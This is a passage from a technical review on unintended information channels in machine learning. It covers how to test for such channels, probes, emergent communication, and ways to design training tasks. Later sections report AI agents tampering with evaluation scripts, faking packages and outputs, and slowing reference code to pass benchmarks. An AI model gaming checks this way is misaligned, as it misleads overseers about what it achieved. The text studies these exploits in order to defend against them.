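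How to test for a channel depends on what exploited it. Trained weights still depend on a channel after it is closed, which is why Lin and colleagues had to retrain Stable Diffusion. An agent that reasons about its task may look for another route to the answer once a channel is closed. Random rewards act only during training, so researchers can't remove them from the finished model and have to train it again in a different way.

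### Four tests

The most direct test is to remove the channel. If the result disappears, the system depended on the channel in some way, though the test doesn't show what the channel supplied. For example, JPEG compression ruined the reconstructions that Chu and colleagues got from CycleGAN. If the result survives, the system may have had another way to reach it.

Another test keeps the channel open but replaces its contents. Random replacements show whether the contents matter. Contents from another example are more informative because they should shift the output towards that example's answer, as they did when Brauer and colleagues transplanted filler between questions. However, the size of the shift doesn't show how much the channel improves accuracy.

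Researchers can also supply the channel without the real input, as Islam and colleagues did when they recovered position from blank images. If the result still appears, the channel is sufficient to produce it, but the network may not rely on that channel when the real input is present. If the result disappears, the network may still use the channel in combination with something else.

Testing a model on material made after its training can show whether it memorised answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, could complete many truncated problems from an old benchmark but none from one published after its release. This test doesn't help when the set-up creates the channel afresh each time. Every new photograph gets the same zero padding, and a project copied today can contain a bug fix that its developers made yesterday. New problems may also be harder, so a lower score on them is weak evidence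 of memorisation without a comparison, such as the scores of models that had not seen the old problems.

Establishing which channel a result came from often takes more than one test, because a system may have two routes to the same result. In an invented example, a classifier is right 72% of the time when it sees an object on a telltale background, 70% with the object alone, 60% with the background alone and 25%, the rate for guessing, with neither. The background alone raises accuracy by 35 points over guessing, but removing it when the object is present lowers accuracy by only two points, so that test by itself would miss the background's effect. If the classifier needed both the object and the background, removing either one would lower its accuracy to 25%. Distinguishing these possibilities requires all four conditions.

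### Communication about noise

An experiment in *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) shows what researchers can learn by giving networks noise, and how easy it is to conclude too much. Two networks develop their own code by playing a game. The Sender receives two photographs of different kinds of things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and information about which one is the target. It sends one of 100 symbols, which have no meaning at first. The Receiver gets the symbol and two photographs in random order, and has to pick the target. If it succeeds, both networks earn a reward of 1. Both networks receive each photograph as 4,096 numbers produced by a ready-made image classifier, rather than as pixels.

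The hope was that symbols would come to stand for kinds of things, such as beavers. In one version of the game, both networks see the same two photographs. In the other, the Receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of things, so the details of any one picture should be less useful. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of networks on each version. With the same photographs, 96 pairs learned to communicate, but with different photographs only 19 did.

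They then calculated, for each network, how similar its internal values were for every pair of photographs. In the same-photograph game, the rank correlation between the similarities in successful Senders and Receivers was 0.98, so the two networks ranked the pairs almost identically. Their correlation with the similarities in the original 4,096 numbers was only 0.33. For example, the similarity between two pictures of avocados was 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the Sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

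The average similarity between pictures of the same kind of thing fell from 1.94 to 0.57 standard deviations above that of all pairs. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the drift, in which the networks lost the ability to tell one beaver from another because the game never required it. Such a loss should have made these pictures more alike.

Finally, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the numbers describing the photographs with random ones. The table shows what percentage of the time the Receiver picked the target; guessing would give 50%.

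| Game used in training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The networks could do this because picking one of two inputs takes only one bit. Suppose both networks use the 17th of the 4,096 numbers, and the Sender sends one symbol if the target has the higher value and another if it has the lower. This code works for any two inputs that differ in that number, whether they are animals or noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni's results fit a code of this kind. When they made the other noise input the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of 1,000 pairs. They found the same patterns with a vocabulary of only two symbols.

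The noise test shows that the code didn't need objects, but the paper goes too far in concluding that the networks had not extracted any information about kinds of things. Networks trained only on identical photographs were still right 72% of the time when the Receiver saw different ones, so their symbols must have carried something that two pictures of a beaver have in common. The networks need not have learned this themselves, because the classifier that produced the 4,096 numbers had been trained to recognise objects, and two beavers will often have similar values for the 17th number.

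In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) found the result unsurprising, since networks can easily win by computing a kind of fingerprint from low-level detail. They made fingerprints less useful by cropping, rotating and recolouring the picture separately for each network. The messages of networks that learned from pixels then carried about as much information about objects as the messages of networks that used a ready-made classifier. An extra task, guessing how the Sender's picture had been rotated, also helped.

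Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, combined this remedy with the noise test. Their Receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. The Sender and Receiver processed images with either separate networks or a shared one. In the table, the first two result columns are percentages. The last column measures how closely the symbols matched object categories, from 0 (no relation) to 1.

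| Pictures in training | Image network | New photographs | Noise | Match with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2 | 43.4 | 0.50 |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8 | 84.7 | Not significant |
| Altered separately | Separate | 81.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Altered separately | Shared | 82.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

Altering the pictures lowered the score on photographs by about ten points, but it stopped the networks from communicating about noise. They also learned much more about objects. A simple classifier trained on the Sender's internal values identified objects with 59–60% accuracy, compared with less than 5% when the networks had trained on identical pictures.

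The first row of the table shows that a code can work on noise and still carry information about objects. Conversely, as Dessì and colleagues recognise, a code's failure on noise does not prove that its symbols stand for objects. Noise looks nothing like a photograph, so a code that depends on low-level detail in photographs might fail on it too. They therefore measured separately how well the symbols matched categories.

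Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, penalised networks whose internal similarities diverged from those in the input. The penalty prevented this divergence, but the networks still did better than chance on noise. Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not establish why, but suggest that closer agreement between Sender and Receiver may have helped. A comparison of single numbers would also explain the result, because a representation that stays faithful to the input also preserves the differences between two noise inputs.

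### When removing something misleads

Removing a channel can give a network input unlike anything it met in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. This is a problem when researchers take the padding out of a finished network. Islam and colleagues therefore also trained networks without padding from the start. On one set of photographs, such a network scored 0.36 at finding the most conspicuous object, compared with 0.78 for a network with padding. But retraining answers a different question. It shows how well a network can learn to do without the channel, not whether the original network used it. (Lower resolution may again account for part of the difference.)

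The oscillator that stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron is misleading in another way. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio* that when they set up the same circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, so the earlier failure did not show that the circuit needed the iron. The circuit did fail if they set its switches in a different order. They suspect that it depended on an initial condition, such as an electric charge, that arose only when the switches were set in a particular sequence. Unplugging the iron presumably disturbed that condition.

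They had better evidence about the circuits that needed an oscilloscope. In a computer simulation, the circuit worked when they replaced the oscilloscope with a plain resistance. This identified the oscilloscope's resistance as the property that mattered, whereas unplugging it could only show that the circuit needed the instrument.

### What a probe can show

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal values, like the readout Islam and colleagues used for position. If it succeeds, the values contain information about the property. But the network may not use that information, and the probe may have done much of the computation itself.

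Mao and colleagues give an extreme example. If a mathematics problem has exactly one right answer, the question determines it. In the notation of information theory,

H(Y | X) = 0

which means that no uncertainty about the answer Y remains once the question X is known. Strictly speaking, then, any complete record of the question contains the answer, even in a network that can't do arithmetic. A powerful enough probe could find the answer by doing the calculation itself.

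Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to test whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. Their probes had to identify which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, using the internal values of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe had to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags the probe's *selectivity*.

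| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is weak evidence about ELMo, because it can memorise so many random tags that it could have memorised most of the real ones too. Even a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a network that had ELMo's basic word vectors but otherwise random weights.

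Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 and 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe exploits this.

Testing a probe on random tags has a weakness. A network that represents words clearly also makes random tags easier to learn, so high accuracy on them is not due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it seem the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the network's values. Memorising an arbitrary list takes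 many bits even when accuracy is high.

Control tasks remain a standard baseline, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks. They work best when they match the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

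To test how much of the position information their readout computed itself, Islam and colleagues enlarged the readout from one layer to three. The correlation between its output and the correct ramp rose from 0.742 to 0.830 when it was given VGG16's internal values, but only from 0.012 to 0.055 when it was given the photographs alone. The larger readout was therefore extracting position information from the network rather than computing it from the photograph.

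A probe can pass its controls even if the network doesn't use the information the probe finds. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were right at least 99.97% of the time, while the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that deleting a single direction (one weighted combination of internal values) is not a test of necessity. If the network still works after the direction the probe reads is deleted, it may be getting the same information from other directions. Training a new probe after the deletion can show whether any of that information is left.

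### The best of many runs

Choosing the best of many runs makes a result look better than it usually is. If the runs' scores follow the same normal distribution, the best of 16 will typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. With a standard deviation of 5 points, selection alone adds about 9 points for 16 runs and 12.5 for 100. The effect was much larger in Mao and colleagues' experiment with random rewards, where the best run ended 62 points above the average.

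When researchers choose the best model from several training runs, testing it on new problems removes any advantage that came from luck on the original test. The result can show how good that model is, but not what the training method usually does. For that, researchers need the average and spread of all the runs.

Bouchacourt and Baroni's table gives results for the best pair of networks from each game. The 87% on noise shows that a pair trained on different photographs can communicate about noise, but not how many pairs can. Only 19 of the 100 pairs had learned that game. Dessì and colleagues repeated their experiments on one of their systems from five different starting points and found negligible variation.

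### Where an ability came from

Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems after training. It may have had the ability all along, training may have brought the ability out, or the model may have gotten the answers from the test itself.

If the same model scores lower when it repeats the test with the channel closed, that is the best evidence that the test supplied the answers. An evaluator testing a coding agent could also plant a wrong fix in the project's history. An agent that submits that fix is copying, while one that submits a correct fix either solved the problem or checked what it found.

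To show that the model already had the ability, an evaluator has to test the original model on new problems with the channel closed. A low score does not rule out the ability, because the prompt or the required answer format may be the cause. The evaluator should therefore try several prompts and answer formats before training starts, then test the original model with the best combination on a separate set of problems.

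Training probably brought out an existing ability if the original model could already solve the problems in some of several attempts, and if training without information about the right answers helps nearly as much, on average, as training with it. Training more likely taught the model something new if only correct feedback helps, and if the trained model solves problems that the original never solves in many attempts. Some cases fall in between, because a model may have some of the necessary skills but be unable to combine them. Two versions of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5% on arithmetic, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. Mao and colleagues' concept of reachability is meant to capture such differences, which the starting score does not reveal. Average results would be firmer evidence than the best runs.

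A score can also come from several channels at once. Access to published fixes added about 14 points to Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-bench Pro, far fewer than one would expect from the number of fixes the model copied. Finding this out required running the model both with and without that access.

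## Designing training tasks with fewer unintended channels

The designer of a training task can close an unintended channel, add noise so that it carries less information, randomise its contents so that they predict nothing, or give the network a legitimate way to get what the channel supplied. The choice depends mostly on whether the designer knows about the channel and whether the task needs it.

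### Closing the channel

Closing a channel works best when the designer knows where it is and the task doesn't need it. Sometimes the fix takes almost no effort, as when Baronio and colleagues ran the candidate kernel before the reference. It is harder when several channels supply the same information. In StyleGAN3, for example, removing the noise inputs helped only after the other sources of positional information were gone.

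If a coding agent can edit the program that calculates its score, that program can be an unintended channel. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two defences on a task where agents had to improve a machine-learning model by editing code in a folder that also contained the evaluation script and the test data. Without defences, scripted attacks changed the script and read the test data in every run. Calculating the score with a clean copy of the script outside the folder stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the test data during training stopped only the reading, so both defences were needed.

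They then gave agents an ordinary instruction to improve the score. The agents tampered with the evaluation in 50% of runs and never tried to read the test data. With the clean copy, successful tampering fell to zero, and the median running time rose by about 25–31%. Full locking added only about 2% for an agent that changed nothing, so most of the added time came from the extra evaluations and checks that active agents triggered. The 50% rate is a poor guide to how often agents tamper in general, because the models were small and old. The runs were also split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may have tampered every time and the other never.

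Blocking known exploits leaves open the ones that nobody has thought of. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automate the search for unknown exploits. They first had three language models look for ways to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it in three ways, so blocking one would have left the other two. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process, or replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

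The hacker-fixer loop therefore repeats three steps:

1. A *hacker* model gets up to three attempts to pass the test without solving the task.
2. If it succeeds, a *fixer* model changes the test to block that exploit.
3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the test's source code, which makes up for some of its weakness compared with later models. On a task about average pooling, for instance, two hackers with the source code noticed that the score was a ratio of two running times and slowed down the reference. One reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without the source code found this trick. Fixers also share their changes, so a repair to one task can protect others that use the same test program.

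Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired benchmarks against stronger models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 0 | 50 | 39 |
| No hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 0 | 39 | 17 |
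| No hints, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61 | 0 | – | – |

All the KernelBench tasks in this experiment use the same test program, so the fixers were in effect repairing one program 100 times. For the same reason, Zhong and colleagues evaluated the result on a single task. Terminal Bench has different tests for each task, which is presumably why so many published exploits still worked there.

The main drawback is that a repaired test may reject legitimate solutions. On KernelBench, the researchers used the reference solution as the solver to save time. The reference never used a certain PyTorch function for compiling custom code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that function along with the real exploits.

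### Adding noise

Sometimes the hidden signal travels along the same route as the intended content. CycleGAN has to pass the map from one generator to the other, so the designer can't close that route but can add noise to it. This works if the noise is much weaker than the intended content, such as roads and parks, but stronger than the hidden signal. In CycleGAN, noise reduced the hidden signal without eliminating it. Too much noise damages the intended content or makes training unstable.

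Noise added to hide a signal has to match the signal's form. Independent noise on each pixel hides fine detail but averages out over a whole image, so hiding the brightness of Stable Diffusion's training images required offset noise.

### Randomising what the channel contains

A designer can also leave a channel fully open but make its contents useless. In the arithmetic test by Soubki and colleagues, the hints stayed in the prompt, but the model ignored them when they were no more accurate than guessing.

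Hints that were right only 10% of the time still carried some information. A model that avoided the hinted option and guessed among the other three would be right 0.9 / 3 = 30% of the time, versus 25% for guessing among all four. The model did not become measurably more likely to follow or avoid wrong hints, perhaps because this gain was so small. It did learn to copy hints that were right half the time, twice the accuracy of guessing. So a channel's contents may not need to be perfectly random, as long as the network gains less from using them than it can from learning the task.

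Parts of the input that are meant to carry no information have to be random relative to both the answer and the rest of the input. Suppose an image has a code of 0 or 1 in two corners, and the label is "cat" when the codes match. Either code alone doesn't help predict the label, but the two together reveal it. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network had to learn a rule of this form.

Randomising can also remove useful information. Outside a test, other people's suggestions are often right, and a model that has learned to ignore them all would lose that information.

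### Atari games and repeated actions

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, and became a standard test for reinforcement learning. Programs were meant to respond to what appeared on the screen. But the console had no built-in source of randomness, so in the emulator a game always started in the same state, and the same joystick actions always produced the same result. A program could therefore do well by memorising a sequence of actions.

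*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and the points they earned. In each new game it mostly replays the best sequence so far, but occasionally departs from it. If the new sequence earns more, it becomes the one to replay. The Brute doesn't need to interpret the screen, and it needs only one trial to determine how many points a sequence earns.

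A common precaution was to begin each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. This gave the game a few dozen possible starting points, after which it was as predictable as before. Machado and colleagues instead put randomness into every moment of play. If a is the action that the program chooses at frame t, the emulator carries out

A_t = a with probability 0.75, or A_{t−1} with probability 0.25

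where A_{t−1} is the action it carried out in the previous frame. They called these *sticky actions*.

The Brute's scores fell from about 6,900 to 300 in Asterix, 1,400 to 150 in Space Invaders, 1,100 to 430 in Beam Rider and 620 to 80 in Seaquest.

If a memorised sequence changes action n times, and each change has a 0.75 probability of taking effect on time, the probability that they all do is 0.75ⁿ. For 20 changes, this is about 0.3%, and a game may need hundreds of changes. But a program that responds to the screen can correct for a late move. If it keeps choosing the same action, the average delay before that action takes effect is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

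Sticky actions make scores vary more, so a fair comparison takes more games. They also penalise any strategy that depends on exact timing, including legitimate ones. Scores with and without sticky actions are not comparable.

### Providing a legitimate route

When a network lacks something it needs for its task, closing one unintended channel may lead it to use another. Providing what it needs directly can prevent this. For example, registers gave vision transformers a place to store information, and a random number tool let language models follow stated probabilities. Coding agents have good reasons to read a project's history, so Liu and colleagues delete only the later commits.

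The designer has to know what the network lacks before adding a route to supply it. Even then, the network may not use the route. Gemma 4, for example, rarely called the random number tool in the game. The network may also use the route for too much, which StegoGAN prevents with a penalty.

Providing a legitimate route also does little to prevent cheating when the shortcut is more rewarding. The tasks of Atinafu and Cohen included a separate validation set that agents could have used to measure their progress honestly. Editing the evaluation script was an easier way to get a high score, and agents still did it in half of the runs.

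### Errors that the training record cannot reveal

It would be convenient if training itself gave some sign that a model was exploiting an unknown channel. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that in general it does not. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check as the source of reward.) In their analysis, the checking program, or *verifier*, accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The average reward is then p, while the share of correct answers is

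p × (1 − q)

Suppose the share of answers that earn reward rises from 50% to 60% during training, while the share of those rewarded answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The average reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%.

Suppose the verifier accepts two different answers to the same question. It gives the same rewards whether only the first is correct, only the second is, or both are. With the same random draws, training therefore makes the same updates and produces the same later answers, so the training record is identical in all three cases. Nobody can tell from the record which answer is wrong, or whether either is. Mao and colleagues' proof about random rewards works in much the same way, since the training there never uses the answer key either.

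No remedy based on the record alone is guaranteed to work, because a correction that makes the wrong answer rarer in one world makes the right answer rarer in the other. Keeping the model close to its starting point is a common precaution, but it can't guarantee an improvement either.

The theorem covers only monitors with no information beyond the rewards about what counts as correct. A reviewer who sees a kernel override the timer knows from understanding the task, not from the rewards, that this does not make the kernel faster. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward. This also requires knowledge beyond the rewards, because somebody first has to decide what the trait is and how to score it.

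An *audit* adds information of this kind. Somebody checks an accepted answer by a more reliable method and records whether it is correct, which rules out every possible world in which the answer has the other label. Moya and colleagues use these labels to calculate a correction to each training update. They prove that the correction makes accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors. In their experiments with simple choice problems and a language model, auditing only some of the answers achieved both.

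Even a modest number of audits can detect a common error. If a share q of accepted answers is wrong, n random audits find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the verifier's error rate q is 5%, n = 60 audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Concluding with 95% confidence that q is below 1% takes about 300 audits that find no errors. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every error, but an auditor who makes the same mistakes as the verifier would find none of them.

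Tests that the agent never sees can serve a similar purpose. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents improved programs step by step on one set of tasks, and the researchers also tested the programs on a hidden set. Scores rose on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of runs on a set of algorithm problems. The share of such cases grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers count all of them as reward hacking, but some could be ordinary overfitting, in which a program fits the visible tasks too closely without exploiting a fault. Hidden tasks show that a gain is not real, but someone still has to read the code to find out why.

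### Varied training and reward-seeking

Randomisation makes training more varied, which may have a drawback. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common in reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including working out what earns reward and doing that.

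The reasoning is simplest if one counts how much practice each strategy gets. Suppose a model makes B attempts, divided equally among M environments, and a share c of what it learns in one environment carries over to each of the others. A strategy that it uses throughout then gets the equivalent of

(B / M) × [1 + (M − 1) × c]

attempts' worth of practice in each environment. With 10,000 attempts in a single environment, every strategy gets 10,000. With 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them (c = 0) gets 100, while a strategy with c = 0.5 gets 5,050.

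*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, examines the competition between reward-seeking and local skills in more detail. In its simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to win when it was rarer at the start. This result assumes that reward-seeking earns more on average from the beginning and transfers to other environments at least as well as local skills do. The model runs training until it converges, so it does not test the prediction about fixed computation.

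Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework in experiments on different training pipelines. Even if the framework correctly describes how traits spread, it may not show how much the variety of environments matters in practice. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with the same amount of computation on few and on many kinds of environment, then measure reward-seeking in each case. *Physics of RL* proposes similar experiments with small language models but reports only simulations.

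Existing measurements of reward-seeking compare stages of training, not degrees of variety, and their results conflict. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during the training of an OpenAI model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated their test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results conflict.

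The prediction is plausible, but it is not a good reason to avoid randomisation. Sticky actions and random hints vary the details of one task, whereas the argument is about adding different kinds of task. Variety also favours every other general strategy, including reading the instructions carefully and doing arithmetic correctly. Reward-seeking has an advantage over these mainly where the reward does not match the intended result. Closing loopholes therefore probably becomes more important as training becomes more varied. Randomising details cannot close them, because every environment still has a reward.

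### When to leave a channel open

A channel is not always worth removing. For example, zero padding helps a network label street scenes, and does no harm if the camera and image size stay the same after deployment. A channel is reasonably safe to leave open if it will still be present and mean the same thing when people use the system.

Whether an agent should be able to look up a solution depends on the purpose of the task. A programmer who wants a bug fixed may be glad if the agent finds the published fix. In a benchmark, looking up the fix spoils the measurement, and in training it teaches the agent to look for answers instead of working them out.

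A channel can also be useful in one stage of the work and not in another. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) deliberately used Atari's determinism to make search easier. Their algorithm returned to promising points in a game exactly as it had left them and explored from there, which let it find long successful sequences of actions. They then trained a neural network on these sequences to play with randomness added. Tested with randomness in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the network averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record, which showed that it did not depend on determinism.
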